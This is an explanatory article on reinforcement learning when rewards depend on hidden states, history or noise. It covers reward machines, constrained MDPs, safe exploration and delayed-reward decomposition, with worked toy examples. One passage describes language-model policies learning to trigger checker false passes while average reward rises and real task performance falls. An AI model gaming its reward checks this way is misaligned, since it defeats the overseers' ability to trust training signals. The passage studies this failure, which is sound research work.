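# Reinforcement learning when rewards depend on hidden states, history and noise: consequences for safe control

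## What reinforcement learning assumes about reward, and three ways the assumption fails

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. Everything outside the agent is the environment. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, a single number that measures success. The agent picks its actions using a rule called the policy. Researchers use this setup for robots, online advertising, clinical trials and, more recently, language models.

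Designers rarely care about one reward on its own. They want the agent to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later reward a little more. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a feel for the size of this: at γ = 0.99 a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it lies fifteen steps ahead and 0.84 if it lies seventeen steps ahead, so the shorter route wins. The value of a state, V(s), is the return an agent can expect on average from that state onward under a given policy. The best achievable value V* obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

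V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · average of V*(s′) ]

In words, the optimal value of a state is the highest average total of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action gives, where the average is over the states the action might lead to. Someone who knows exactly how the environment behaves can solve this equation by iteration. They start with any guess for V, substitute it into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

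The function R(s, a) gives the expected reward for taking action a in state s. This form relies on the Markov assumption that expected reward depends only on the current state and action (and, in some versions, the next state). Individual rewards can still vary. If an action yields 3 today and 5 tomorrow, the assumption still holds as long as the average is 4 regardless of what happened earlier. It fails when the average depends on something that s leaves out.

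### Learning values from experience

An agent usually starts without knowing R or the transition probabilities and can learn only from its own trials. It must then work out which earlier actions caused a reward or a failure, a problem called credit assignment. There are two basic techniques, and many practical algorithms combine them.

Monte Carlo learning plays an episode to the end, adds up the rewards that followed each state, and moves its estimate of V(s) slightly towards that total. The total uses only observed rewards, not estimates of future ones. But it depends on many random rewards and transitions, so the value estimates have high variance, and the learner cannot update them until the episode ends.

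Temporal-difference learning updates after every step. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives r, it shifts V(s) towards r + γV(s′), using its current estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards still to come. Murphy illustrates this with a corridor of three cells, a reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.9. The last cell has a value of 1 after the first episode, the middle cell has 0.9 after the second, and the first cell has 0.81 after the third, so credit moves back one cell per episode. Q-learning, the best-known version, stores a value for every pair of state and action. In a problem small enough for a table, it provably converges to the optimal values if it tries every pair infinitely often and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate.

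That proof also needs the Markov assumption. Hyde and Santos (2024) state in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* that unless both transitions and reward are Markov, "expectations have no stable solution". They look for what they call reward conflicts, which are pairs of records in the agent's log with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. A conflict proves that a deterministic account of the reward is missing something. This could be something in the past, a hidden fact about the present, or noise, and the conflict alone doesn't show which.

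### When the past matters

A robot might earn a reward of 1 for entering an office, but only if it has picked up coffee on the way. If its state records only its location, the reward for entering the office is 1 on some trips and 0 on others, because it depends on history that the state doesn't record.

Temporal-difference learning fails here because it gives the same credit to picking up the coffee and walking past the machine. Both actions lead to the same stretch of corridor, which has a single value averaged over trips with and without coffee. A Monte Carlo learner compares the total reward from each trip, so it does learn that trips with a pickup earn more, but its estimates have higher variance.

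A designer can fix this by adding the missing fact to the state. One extra bit, "has coffee", makes the reward Markov again, and a reward machine (a small finite-state machine that tracks the relevant events) is a systematic way to build such bits. Murphy points out that in principle a designer can always restore the Markov property by expanding the state to hold the entire past. In practice, the state space quickly becomes too large, since four actions allow about a million different sequences in ten steps.

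Some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward function, even when the agent sees the full state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such tasks exist for each of three ways of specifying a task. For example, a designer might want the agent to turn left in both of two rooms or right in both, but never left in one and right in the other. Any reward that makes left-left and right-right equally optimal from either room must make left and right equally good in each room, so the mixed policies are optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express three classes of task. One class is risk-sensitive tasks, which include many safety requirements and in which the designer cares about the spread of outcomes as well as their average.

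### Noise that averages out and noise that does not

Now suppose the state is complete but the agent receives the true reward plus an error. If the error averages zero for every state and action, the observed reward has the same average R(s, a) as the true one. The Bellman equation therefore stays the same, and so does the policy that maximises expected return. The error does change how much data the agent needs.

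How much more is easy to work out. Let two actions have average rewards that differ by Δ, and let σ be the standard deviation of a single observed reward. After n independent trials of each action, each sample average has variance σ²/n and the difference between them has variance 2σ²/n. For the true gap to equal two standard errors, Δ must equal 2√(2σ²/n), which gives

n = 8σ²/Δ²

With Δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the learner needs 800 trials of each action. Tripling the noise to σ = 3 raises this ninefold, to 7,200. In both cases, the learner will still rank the two actions in the wrong order about 2% of the time.

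Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a matching result for REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient method. Such methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, without a table of values, in a direction estimated from sampled episodes to raise the return. With independent zero-mean reward noise, that estimate stays correct on average. The noise adds variance of at most σ²HW²/(K(1 − γ)²), where H is the number of steps in an episode, K is the number of episodes averaged, and W reflects how sharply the action probabilities respond to the parameters. This bound is inversely proportional to the number of episodes, but at γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the bound still allows a lot of added variance in long tasks. Timor and colleagues also use the bound to decide how to spend money on reward labels. If doubling the spending per label more than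 halves the noise variance, it is better to buy more accurate labels. If it reduces the variance by less than half, it is better to buy more of the cheaper ones.

All of this requires the error to have zero mean. When the error has a bias b(s, a), the same paper shows that the average direction equals the true one plus the gradient of the total expected bias, which extra episodes don't remove. If a sensor adds 0.3 to every reward in an episode of fixed length, all policies' returns rise equally, so this gradient is zero and the average direction is still correct. But if the sensor adds 0.3 in only one room, a simple case of corrupted reward, the bias draws the agent into that room.

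It is therefore useful to classify reward errors by whether they vary with what the agent does. The clearest definitions come from work on language models trained with verifiable rewards, where an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong and the mark serves as the reward. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if, given the true reward, it is independent of the question and the answer, and systematic if it depends on them, as when a checker rejects correct answers in an unusual format. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, call a systematic error exploitable if it rewards wrong answers and the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

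Random error in this sense need not have zero mean. If a checker randomly passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but right answers still earn more, and when each answer earns exactly one reward, the best policy depends only on that order. In general, the error multiplies the gap by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the rate of false passes and ρ⁻ is the rate of false failures. It pushes the learner toward wrong answers only when the two rates sum to more than 1.

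Systematic errors have no such stable rate, because the agent's behaviour changes during training and the error rate changes with it. A loophole that affects one answer in a thousand at the start can affect nearly all of them by the end. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, and also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. They concluded that false passes the policy can learn to trigger may stall or wreck learning, sometimes even when they are rare at first. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that average reward can rise while performance on the intended task declines, so monitoring the reward alone can't rule out these failures.

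### Press or wait

The remaining way the assumption fails is that reward can depend on a hidden state. A toy example shows why this is easy to confuse with noise. An agent repeatedly chooses whether to press a button or wait. Waiting gives a reward of 0. Pressing gives +1 if the machine behind the button is in state A, but if it is in state B, pressing gives −10 and harms someone. The agent can't see the machine's state, which is B in 5% of rounds, independently from round to round.

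The average reward for pressing is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = +0.45. A learner without memory or any other information will therefore settle on pressing every time, and one press in twenty does harm. In its log, pressing looks like an ordinary action with noisy rewards (mean 0.45, standard deviation about 2.4). The learner does what the previous calculation recommends for noise. It collects more trials and relies on the average, which is correct.

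Now suppose a warning lamp is lit in 10% of rounds, including every B round, and that the chance of B is 50% when it is lit. Pressing under a lit lamp gives an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, so the agent should wait. An agent that presses only when the lamp is dark averages 0.90 per round, twice what it would get without the lamp, and harms nobody. The apparent noise had a cause that the agent could partly observe, and averaging over the noise discarded that information.

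Such a problem is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its underlying state is Markov, but the agent receives only observations of it. A policy that reacts only to the latest observation is generally suboptimal. The ideal agent keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given what it has observed so far, and updates it by Bayes' rule. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) sets out the standard reduction, which treats the belief as the state and averages each action's reward over the hidden states, weighted by the belief. The result is an ordinary, fully observed decision process, so the Bellman equation applies again. If p is the believed probability of B, the expected reward for pressing is 1 − 11p, so the agent should press whenever p is below 1/11, or about 9%. It therefore presses at 5% and waits at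 50%.

Beliefs solve the problem in theory, but Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable" in general. Practitioners instead use substitutes, such as giving the agent its last few observations or using a recurrent neural network that carries a summary of the past. These networks often do well, but they typically don't plan actions to gain information, which would matter if the agent had to give up some reward to look at the lamp.

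*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) notes that the belief update ignores reward in the standard formulation. That would be a strange choice for press-or-wait, since a payment of −10 proves that the state was B. Ignoring the payment makes no difference while the rounds are independent, but if B tended to last for several rounds, an agent that left the payment out of its belief update would go straight back to pressing.

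### Limits on harm

A reward of −10 for the damage counts towards the same total as the +1s, so enough +1s can outweigh it. The main alternative is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the environment returns a safety cost separately from the reward. The agent must maximise expected return while keeping expected total cost below a limit d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the common framework for safe reinforcement learning.

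Suppose each press in state B has a safety cost of 1, and the limit is 0.01 per round. Always pressing costs 0.05 per round, five times the limit. Without the lamp, the agent does best by pressing at random in one round out of five, which gives a cost of 0.01 and a reward of 0.09. The theory of these processes allows for such randomising, since the optimal policy may have to mix actions to meet the limit exactly. With the lamp, the agent earns 0.90 at zero cost. Without the lamp, it therefore loses nine tenths of the achievable reward under the safety limit, compared with half when there is no limit.

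Many algorithms enforce the limit by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward and training on the result. They raise λ when the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent is below it. Without the lamp, pressing is worth 0.45 − 0.05λ, which reaches zero at λ = 9. The agent always presses when λ is below 9 and never presses when it is above 9, so λ has to settle around 9, with the agent alternating between the two behaviors.

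A limit on expected cost still permits harm if the harm is rare enough. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast it with limits that must hold at every step, such as the maximum torque on a robot's joint, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. If the button has a rule of this type, "never press in state B", an agent without the lamp can only wait forever.

The same survey defines safety as something the agent must maintain during training as well as after it. Safe exploration means learning by trial without breaking the safety limits during the trials, which is difficult even in the toy example. The learner needs about 114 presses before the average payment for pressing is two standard errors above zero, and five or six of those presses will hit state B. Adding the lamp doesn't help until the agent has learned what the lamp means. A common exploration rule, ε-greedy, takes the action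 that currently looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks one at random, whether or not the lamp is lit. The convergence proof for Q-learning also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including pressing under a lit lamp, where every second press does damage.

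## A delivery robot whose reward depends on what happened earlier

An office robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee, but only if someone has rung a bell to request it and nobody has served it yet. The robot's state records its location, whether it holds a cup and whether the bell is ringing at that moment, but not whether the bell rang earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) opens with a task of this kind.

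### One state, two rewards

When the bell rings at nine o'clock, the robot fetches a cup, hands it over at the office and receives a reward of 1. Ten minutes later it hands over a second cup that nobody requested and receives 0. The two hand-overs have the same state, action and next state in the log but different rewards, so they form a reward conflict of the kind Hyde and Santos look for.

Q-learning has a single table entry for both, and after each visit it applies the update

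Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where α is the step size. With α = 0.1 and no later rewards, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a paid hand-over and falls to 0.45 after an unpaid one. If half the hand-overs pay, the estimate hovers around 0.5, a reward the robot never actually receives.

The averaging becomes a problem once making coffee carries a penalty. Suppose the penalty for making and carrying a cup is 0.3. Delivering then looks worth q − 0.3, where q is the share of deliveries that meet an open request. Gaon and Brafman point out that such a robot may learn to always make coffee or never make it, depending on the size of the penalty and how often people ask.

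Another problem is that q depends on the robot's own behaviour, because a request stays open until someone serves it. Suppose the robot chooses between delivering and waiting in each round, and a new request arrives with probability 0.2 if none is open. A robot that delivers every round finds an open request 20% of the time and averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so its estimate falls below zero and it stops. It then delivers only when its exploration rule picks that action, say one round in twenty. By then the chance that a request is open is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Deliveries now average almost 0.7, so the estimate rises above zero and the robot starts again. The estimate and the robot's average reward both stay near zero. A robot that could detect whether a request was open would deliver only then and average 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 per round.

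If the robot explores by a fixed rule, q settles. Kara proved that Q-learning on a state space divided into cells (a plain table is the simplest case) can converge even when states and costs are non-Markov, provided the underlying process has stable long-run averages. Kara also showed that, for the easier task of evaluating a fixed policy, the limit comes from an auxiliary Markov decision process. In the coffee task, that amounts to solving a different problem, in which every hand-over gives the average reward.

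### A reward machine for coffee

The robot needs to know whether a request is open. A reward machine supplies that fact. It has a finite set of machine states, a starting state, and two functions that take the current machine state u and an event: δᵤ gives the next machine state and δᵣ gives the reward. A labelling function L turns each step of the robot (s, a, s′) into an event, or into no event, which leaves the machine where it is. The coffee task needs two machine states and two events:

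| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open request | Bell | Open request | 0 |
| No open request | Delivery | No open request | 0 |
| Open request | Bell | Open request | 0 |
| Open request | Delivery | No open request | 1 |

The cost of 0.3 stays in the environment's ordinary reward R_E, which the robot receives as well.

The next step is to combine the environment and the machine into one decision process, called their product. Its states are pairs (s, u). The robot moves from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with the environment's probability T(s, a, s′) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. The reward is R_E(s, a, s′) + δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)), which depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair. The product is therefore Markov, and standard algorithms work on it. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of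 Non-Markovian Reward Models*, proved that every strategy has the same expected payoff in the product as in the original problem, so a strategy that is optimal for the product is also optimal for the original problem.

Q-learning on the product uses the same update, with (s, u) in place of s. In the round-by-round example, delivering from the kitchen now has one entry for when no request is open, where the immediate reward is always −0.3, and another for when a request is open, where it is always +0.7. The robot learns to deliver only when a request is open. The corridor also has separate values for the two cases, so credit for a rewarded delivery can pass back through it one step at a time.

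A machine can track a safety rule in the same way if it is given labels for the relevant events. A person can write these labels, or a model can learn them. Rens and colleagues mention the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant, where operators must carry out the steps in a set order.

### What the extra states cost

A 12 × 9 office map has 108 states if we count only locations, and its product with the coffee machine has 216. If ten people can each have an open request, the machine needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and the product has 110,592. If the robot must also serve them in the order they asked, the machine has to record the whole queue. Ten people can form 9,864,101 different queues, including the empty one, so the product has about 1.07 billion states.

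Ordinary Q-learning fills in each of these entries from separate experience. Much of that work is redundant, since a corridor is just as long whether or not someone is waiting for coffee. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, reduce this redundancy with an algorithm called QR-Max. It builds on R-max, an older method that initially assumes every untried action leads to the highest possible reward, which drives the agent to explore. Once R-max has enough samples of an action in a state, it replaces the assumption with measured averages and plans again.

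Applied directly to the product, R-max must sample every combination of location, machine state and action. QR-Max learns the environment's transitions separately, once for each location and action, and the machine's transitions once for each machine state and new location. If |S|, |Q| and |A| are the numbers of environment states, machine states and actions, the number of samples falls from the order of |S||Q||A|m to |S||A|m_E + |S||Q|m_Q, where each m is the number of samples treated as enough for one combination. For a deterministic machine, m_Q = 1 is enough. Trapasso and colleagues set m_E = 39. With m also at 39, 108 locations, four actions and the 1,024-state machine, the count falls from about 17.3 million to 127,440.

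They tested the algorithm on grid maps and counted the steps each method needed before its policy was statistically indistinguishable from the optimal one. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Task | QR-Max | QR-Max, machine given | R-max on the product | Q-learning, machine given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a letter, then coffee, and deliver both (10 × 10) | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
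| Office with walls and ornaments (12 × 9) | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| Good and ordinary coffee machines (15 × 15) | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

When the reward machine is given, QR-Max can reuse each real step for every machine state by working out what would have happened had the machine been in that state. The last row shows the benefit of optimism. The reward is 1,000 for coffee from the distant coffee machine and 1 for coffee from the nearer one, but Q-learning spent millions of steps on the nearer one.

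In the second task, touching an ornament carries a penalty of 100, which the robot discovers by touching ornaments. QR-Max is optimistic about unknown moves, and it treats a move as unknown until it has 39 samples of it. Learning this way is acceptable on a simulated map but not in an office with real vases.

### Learning the machine from experience

QR-Max doesn't need the machine's rules in advance, but it must observe the machine's current state. A robot that can't observe this state has to work out from its rewards which past events matter.

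Gaon and Brafman do this with automata learning, a set of methods for reconstructing a finite-state machine from examples of its behaviour. Their machine gives only a yes or no, according to whether a history earns the reward. The robot explores and stores its histories, an automata learner proposes a machine, the machine's state joins the robot's state, and reinforcement learning continues on the product. They combined two reinforcement learners, Q-learning and R-max, with two automata learners:

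- L* builds a machine by asking about chosen histories. A membership query asks whether one particular sequence earns the reward. An equivalence query asks whether the proposed machine is right, and the answer is either yes or a counterexample. The robot answers the first type by trying to perform the sequence, and the second by exploring until a reward contradicts the machine.
- EDSM works from the existing log. It arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches whose outcomes don't conflict. Merging is how it generalises to histories it has never seen, and one bad early merge can spoil the result.

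Their simplest test rewarded particular sequences of lever pulls, such as pulling lever 1 four times and then lever 3. Plain Q-learning and R-max scored zero because their final policies always pull the same lever. Both versions with L* did much better than those with EDSM, since a robot can easily perform any sequence of pulls that L* queries.

The harder test was a 5 × 5 grid with stains to clean and fruit to collect, where moves went as intended only 60% of the time. When the reward was for picking up fruit after cleaning every stain, R-max with the correct machine supplied found the best policy in about 2 million steps, and R-max with EDSM came close after about 8 million. L* made no significant progress, because the robot could rarely reproduce the exact sequence L* needed. After a set number of failed attempts, the program recorded the sequence as unrewarded, which could give L* a false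 answer. When the reward was for picking fruit straight after two moves to the right, L* reached the best policy after about 10 million steps and EDSM got stuck on a worse one. None of the four combinations did well with two such rewards at once.

Gaon and Brafman prove that the L* versions converge to an optimal policy in the limit if a finite-state machine can describe the reward and the underlying learner converges while continuing to try every action in every state. The need to keep trying every action in every state is also what makes safe exploration difficult.

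Rens and colleagues address the problem of reproducing sequences by assuming that the robot already knows how its environment changes and only the reward is unknown. A planner can then compute how to produce a requested sequence in the fewest expected steps, including resets to the start. Their machines output numerical rewards directly. A domain expert also supplies a payoff that should be achievable. If the best policy under the current machine falls short of that payoff, the machine must be wrong, and the robot acts at random until it finds a counterexample. If the target is realistic, the method is certain to end up with a machine whose best policy has a predicted payoff at least that high. Following that policy either earns the predicted payoff or reveals an error in the machine.

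In the researchers' office test, a robot asked two people whether they wanted mail or a doughnut and then had to bring each person the item they had asked for. Learning took 6,060 membership queries on average, and the learned machine was smaller than the one the researchers had written. The method clearly beat a deep Q-network that received counts of past observations but not their order.

Learning this way is unsafe because the robot answers a membership query by carrying out the sequence, even if it is harmful. Random search for counterexamples is no safer. Rens and colleagues leave safe learning of such models as an open challenge.

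All of this assumes that something turns raw steps into useful events or that the machine can read every state directly. Hyde and Santos's method needs no event labels. It assigns a machine state to the start and end of every step in the log. Each history must begin in the starting state, each step must start in the machine state where the previous one ended, and the same step from the same machine state must always lead to the same next machine state. No reward conflicts may remain once machine states are included. An integer-programming solver first looks for an assignment with two machine states, then adds one more at a time until it finds a solution. It picks the solution with the fewest steps that change the machine's state. Hyde and Santos call these steps hidden triggers, and in the coffee task the bell would be one.

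A Q-learning agent then acts on the result, and any new conflict goes back to the solver. Early machines were often wrong, but their policies performed so badly that the agent soon revealed the errors. The agent eventually performed optimally on all four tasks in a grid office, and the solver needed only about 4 to 44 histories. The solver's total running time grew much faster than the number of histories, from 0.1 seconds for delivering coffee to 12,000 seconds for patrolling four rooms in order.

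Intermediate rewards made the solver much faster. In a task about cooking and eating breakfast, it took 4.4 seconds when each stage had its own reward and 1,103 seconds when the whole reward came at the end. When washing up was added, it took 154 seconds with a reward for each stage, but found no stable solution within 100,000 seconds with a single reward at the end.

These methods require the reward to be an exact function of history. A conflict caused by random error has no trigger, so a solver that must remove every conflict will produce a false one. Gaon and Brafman acknowledge that separating random Markov rewards from history-dependent ones is difficult and probably needs more exploration. If the robot detects events incorrectly, for example by mishearing a bell, the machine's state becomes hidden.

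### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In the coffee task, the designer knows what to pay for and the state lacks a fact. A separate question is which tasks a designer can express at all with a Markov reward on a given set of states. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers three ways to specify a task:

- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make all of them optimal from the start and every other policy strictly worse.
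- A partial ordering of policies, for example some excellent, some tolerable and some to avoid.
- A partial ordering of trajectories, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal within twenty".

One of its counterexamples is the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The argument about the two rooms also applies here. Suppose a robot in a ring-shaped corridor may patrol clockwise forever or anticlockwise forever but must never turn back, and some reward based on cell and action makes exactly these two policies optimal. Each policy passes through every cell, and a policy that is optimal from the start must also be optimal from every cell it reaches, since otherwise a better continuation from there would raise the total. Both directions are therefore optimal in every cell, so policies that choose different directions in different cells are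 optimal too, including one that sends the robot back and forth between two cells. A reward based on cell and action therefore cannot make both patrols optimal without also making this back-and-forth policy optimal.

A reward machine can do this, but it needs three states: no move yet, last move clockwise, and last move anticlockwise. It gives a reward of 1 for the first move and for every move that repeats the previous direction, so the robot gets no reward for a move that reverses direction.

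A designer can find out in advance whether a set of acceptable policies is expressible. A policy's value from the start is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later occurrences discounted. This sum is linear in the unknown rewards, so a linear program can search for rewards that make the acceptable policies tie and beat, by as large a margin as possible, every other policy that differs from one of them in a single state. The program runs in polynomial time and either returns a suitable reward or shows that none exists. In experiments on small random environments, some tasks were inexpressible under nearly every setting, and more were inexpressible when the acceptable policies differed widely. However, the method needs a full description of the environment, and a task can be expressible in each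 of two environments even if no single reward works in both.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* applies a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies in the same order as the task does. The full ranking matters because training on a complex problem rarely finds the best policy. A Markov reward can always meet the weaker standard of making one chosen policy optimal, as long as that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

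Under the stricter standard, a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes three common forms of safety requirement: putting safety strictly first and using performance to break ties, maximising the worst result across several objectives, and maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold, as in a constrained Markov decision process. The same limit applies to multi-objective tasks that don't concern safety, such as a robot balancing speed against battery use.

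Markov rewards also can't express some risk-sensitive tasks. A cautious designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution with a concave utility function, which gives each additional unit less weight. The paper proves that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories identically, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. Rescaling and shifting don't change any choice between gambles, so no other Markov reward with the same ranking can add the caution. This caution is a safety requirement when harm appears as a very low return.

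The remaining class, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. Two examples are "always be able to return to the start" and "never enter a state from which an accident could quickly follow". Both are safety requirements, and the second leaves a margin in case the simulator underestimates danger. In any one known environment, the designer can list the states with no way back, so an ordinary reward can reproduce such a task. But no single reward can do so in every environment, unless the modal condition makes no real difference.

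### The case for scalar reward, and the limits of a richer state

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Its most careful defence is *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), which treats a goal as a preference between possible outcomes and works out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. As *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes, the 2022 paper allows partially observable environments and policies that use the whole history, so its result also covers agents that don't see a full Markov state.

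Bowling and colleagues start with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The designer must be able to compare any two outcomes, and the preferences must contain no cycles. Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles must not reverse the preference between them, and no outcome can be so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs every possible gain. Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about how preferences carry over time. A scalar reward can represent any preferences that satisfy all of these axioms, though the discount may need to vary from step to step.

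This argument is strong. A designer who cannot say which of two outcomes is better can teach the robot little about choosing between them, whatever form the training signal takes. If someone's preferences are cyclic, no choice of algorithm will fix that.

The axioms still rule out some goals that people hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that a scalar reward cannot represent goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. "No amount of coffee is worth an injury" is a goal of the second kind. If the reward is −1,000 for an injury and 1 for a cup of coffee, the robot will accept any risk of injury below one in a thousand for each cup. A defender of scalar rewards can answer that giving safety strict priority is worse, since every trip carries some risk and the robot would never leave its charging dock. That answer is persuasive for ordinary risks, but safety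 then depends on someone choosing the right penalty.

The other standard defence is that the apparent counterexamples arise only because the state leaves out too much information. Adding the missing history works for the coffee robot and the ring-shaped corridor. It also works for risk aversion if the state includes the total reward so far. In an episode without discounting, the designer can set each step's reward to the change in utility, and these rewards add up to the utility of the final total, minus a constant. With a square-root utility, the certain return of 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66, so the robot takes the 5.

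One limit of this defence is that it needs extra states. A reward machine also has finitely many states, so it cannot keep an exact count of requests if their number can grow without bound. Ordinary reward machines don't model precise deadlines either, such as "within five minutes of the bell", so *About Time* (Majumdar, Raha and colleagues, 2025) adds timing constraints to them.

Some safety requirements cannot be enforced through reward alone, however much memory the robot has. In the press-or-wait example without the lamp, the limit on expected harm made it best to press with probability one in five. In a single round, that policy is a mixture of pressing and waiting, so under any reward its expected value lies between theirs and it can never be strictly better than both. The limit applies to an average over possible outcomes, which cannot be determined from any single outcome, so enforcing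 it requires a separate cost signal. Memory is also not enough for modal requirements, but for a different reason. They concern what could happen, and even a perfect log of every door a robot has passed through may not show whether the next one locks behind it.

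## A task that pays only at the end: finding which actions earned the reward

A workshop repairs and sells pocket watches. An agent decides whether to repair each watch that comes in, and learns only after delivery whether the job made a profit. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce a method for rewards that arrive late. Unlike the coffee robot's state, this agent's state can record everything the reward depends on. If it does, the reward is Markov, but learning is still slow.

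*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) turned the example into a test with exact figures. The agent sees one of four equally common brands and chooses whether to repair the watch. Nothing it does in the next 50 steps matters. Two kinds of transport trouble can occur at random during those steps. One has a 10% chance per step and costs 0.1 each time, and the other has a 5% chance and costs 7. Together they cost 18 on average over the 50 steps.

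| Brand | Sale price | Repair | Brand-specific delivery | Transport trouble | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 1 | 0.5 | 18 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 28 | 4 | 2.5 | 18 | +3.5 |
| 2 | 31 | 5 | 4.5 | 18 | +3.5 |
| 3 | 59 | 24.5 | 18 | 18 | −1.5 |

Declining a watch earns 0, so the agent should repair brands 1 and 2 only.

### How delay and noise make each other worse

A Monte Carlo learner averages the final profit of each brand's repairs. The profit on a single repair has a standard deviation of about 11, and 97% of its variance comes from transport trouble, which is unrelated to the brand. The learner needs about 40 repairs of brand 1 and about 213 of brand 0 for each average to lie two standard errors from zero. If it could remove the variance caused by transport trouble, about six repairs of brand 0 would be enough.

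Temporal-difference learning has a different problem: its estimates can be slow to reflect a reward many steps away. Suppose the final reward is always 1, every estimate starts at 0 and the step size is α. In each episode, every estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the next step's estimate, and the last one moves towards the reward. After m episodes, the estimate i steps from the reward equals the probability of getting at least i heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. With α = 1, the estimate 50 steps from the reward reaches 1 after 50 episodes. With α = 0.1, it is still less than 0.001 after 300 episodes and about 0.5 after 500.

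A step size of 1 works only because this payment never varies. If the payment is random, each estimate repeats one past payment, so the learner needs smaller steps to average out the noise. A plain average of all payments uses a step size of 1/m in episode m, so the expected number of heads grows only with the logarithm of m. The estimate ten steps back then takes roughly 10,000 episodes to reach half the payment, and the estimate twenty steps back takes more than 100 million. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove more generally that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct its bias grows exponentially with the delay.

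### Turning one late payment into immediate rewards

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call their solution return decomposition. It has four steps:

1. The program stores completed episodes and trains a network to predict the final return after every step. They use an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.
2. The new reward for each step is the current prediction minus the previous one.
3. If the last prediction differs from the actual return, the program adds the difference at the end as a correction.
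4. The agent trains on the new rewards, and its new episodes go back into training the network.

In a shorter version of the watch task, a repaired watch earns 10.5 if transport goes well. It travels in two legs, each with a 50% chance of a delay that costs 7, so the average profit is 3.5. In one episode, only the first leg is delayed, and the customer takes 0.5 off the price for an unexpected scratch, so the return is 3.

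| Step | Event | Original reward | Predicted return | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent accepts the repair | 0 | 3.5 | +3.5 |
| 2 | First leg, with a delay | 0 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 3 | Second leg, no delay | 0 | 3.5 | +3.5 |
| 4 | The customer pays | 3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| End | Correction | | | −0.5 |

If both legs had delays and there was no scratch, the return would be −3.5, and a Monte Carlo learner would lower its estimate for accepting the job. Under the new rewards, accepting still earns +3.5 and each delay gets −3.5.

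The new rewards add up to the original return because every prediction except the last is added once and subtracted once, and the correction replaces the last prediction with the actual return. Every episode therefore keeps its return, so every policy keeps its average return and the best policy stays the best. This holds even if the network predicts badly. Predictions of 2, 5, 1 and 4 would give rewards of 2, 3, −4 and 3 and a correction of −1, which again add up to 3. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves the same result for partially observable problems.

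The argument assumes no discounting, because moving a discounted reward to an earlier step would change its weight against other rewards.

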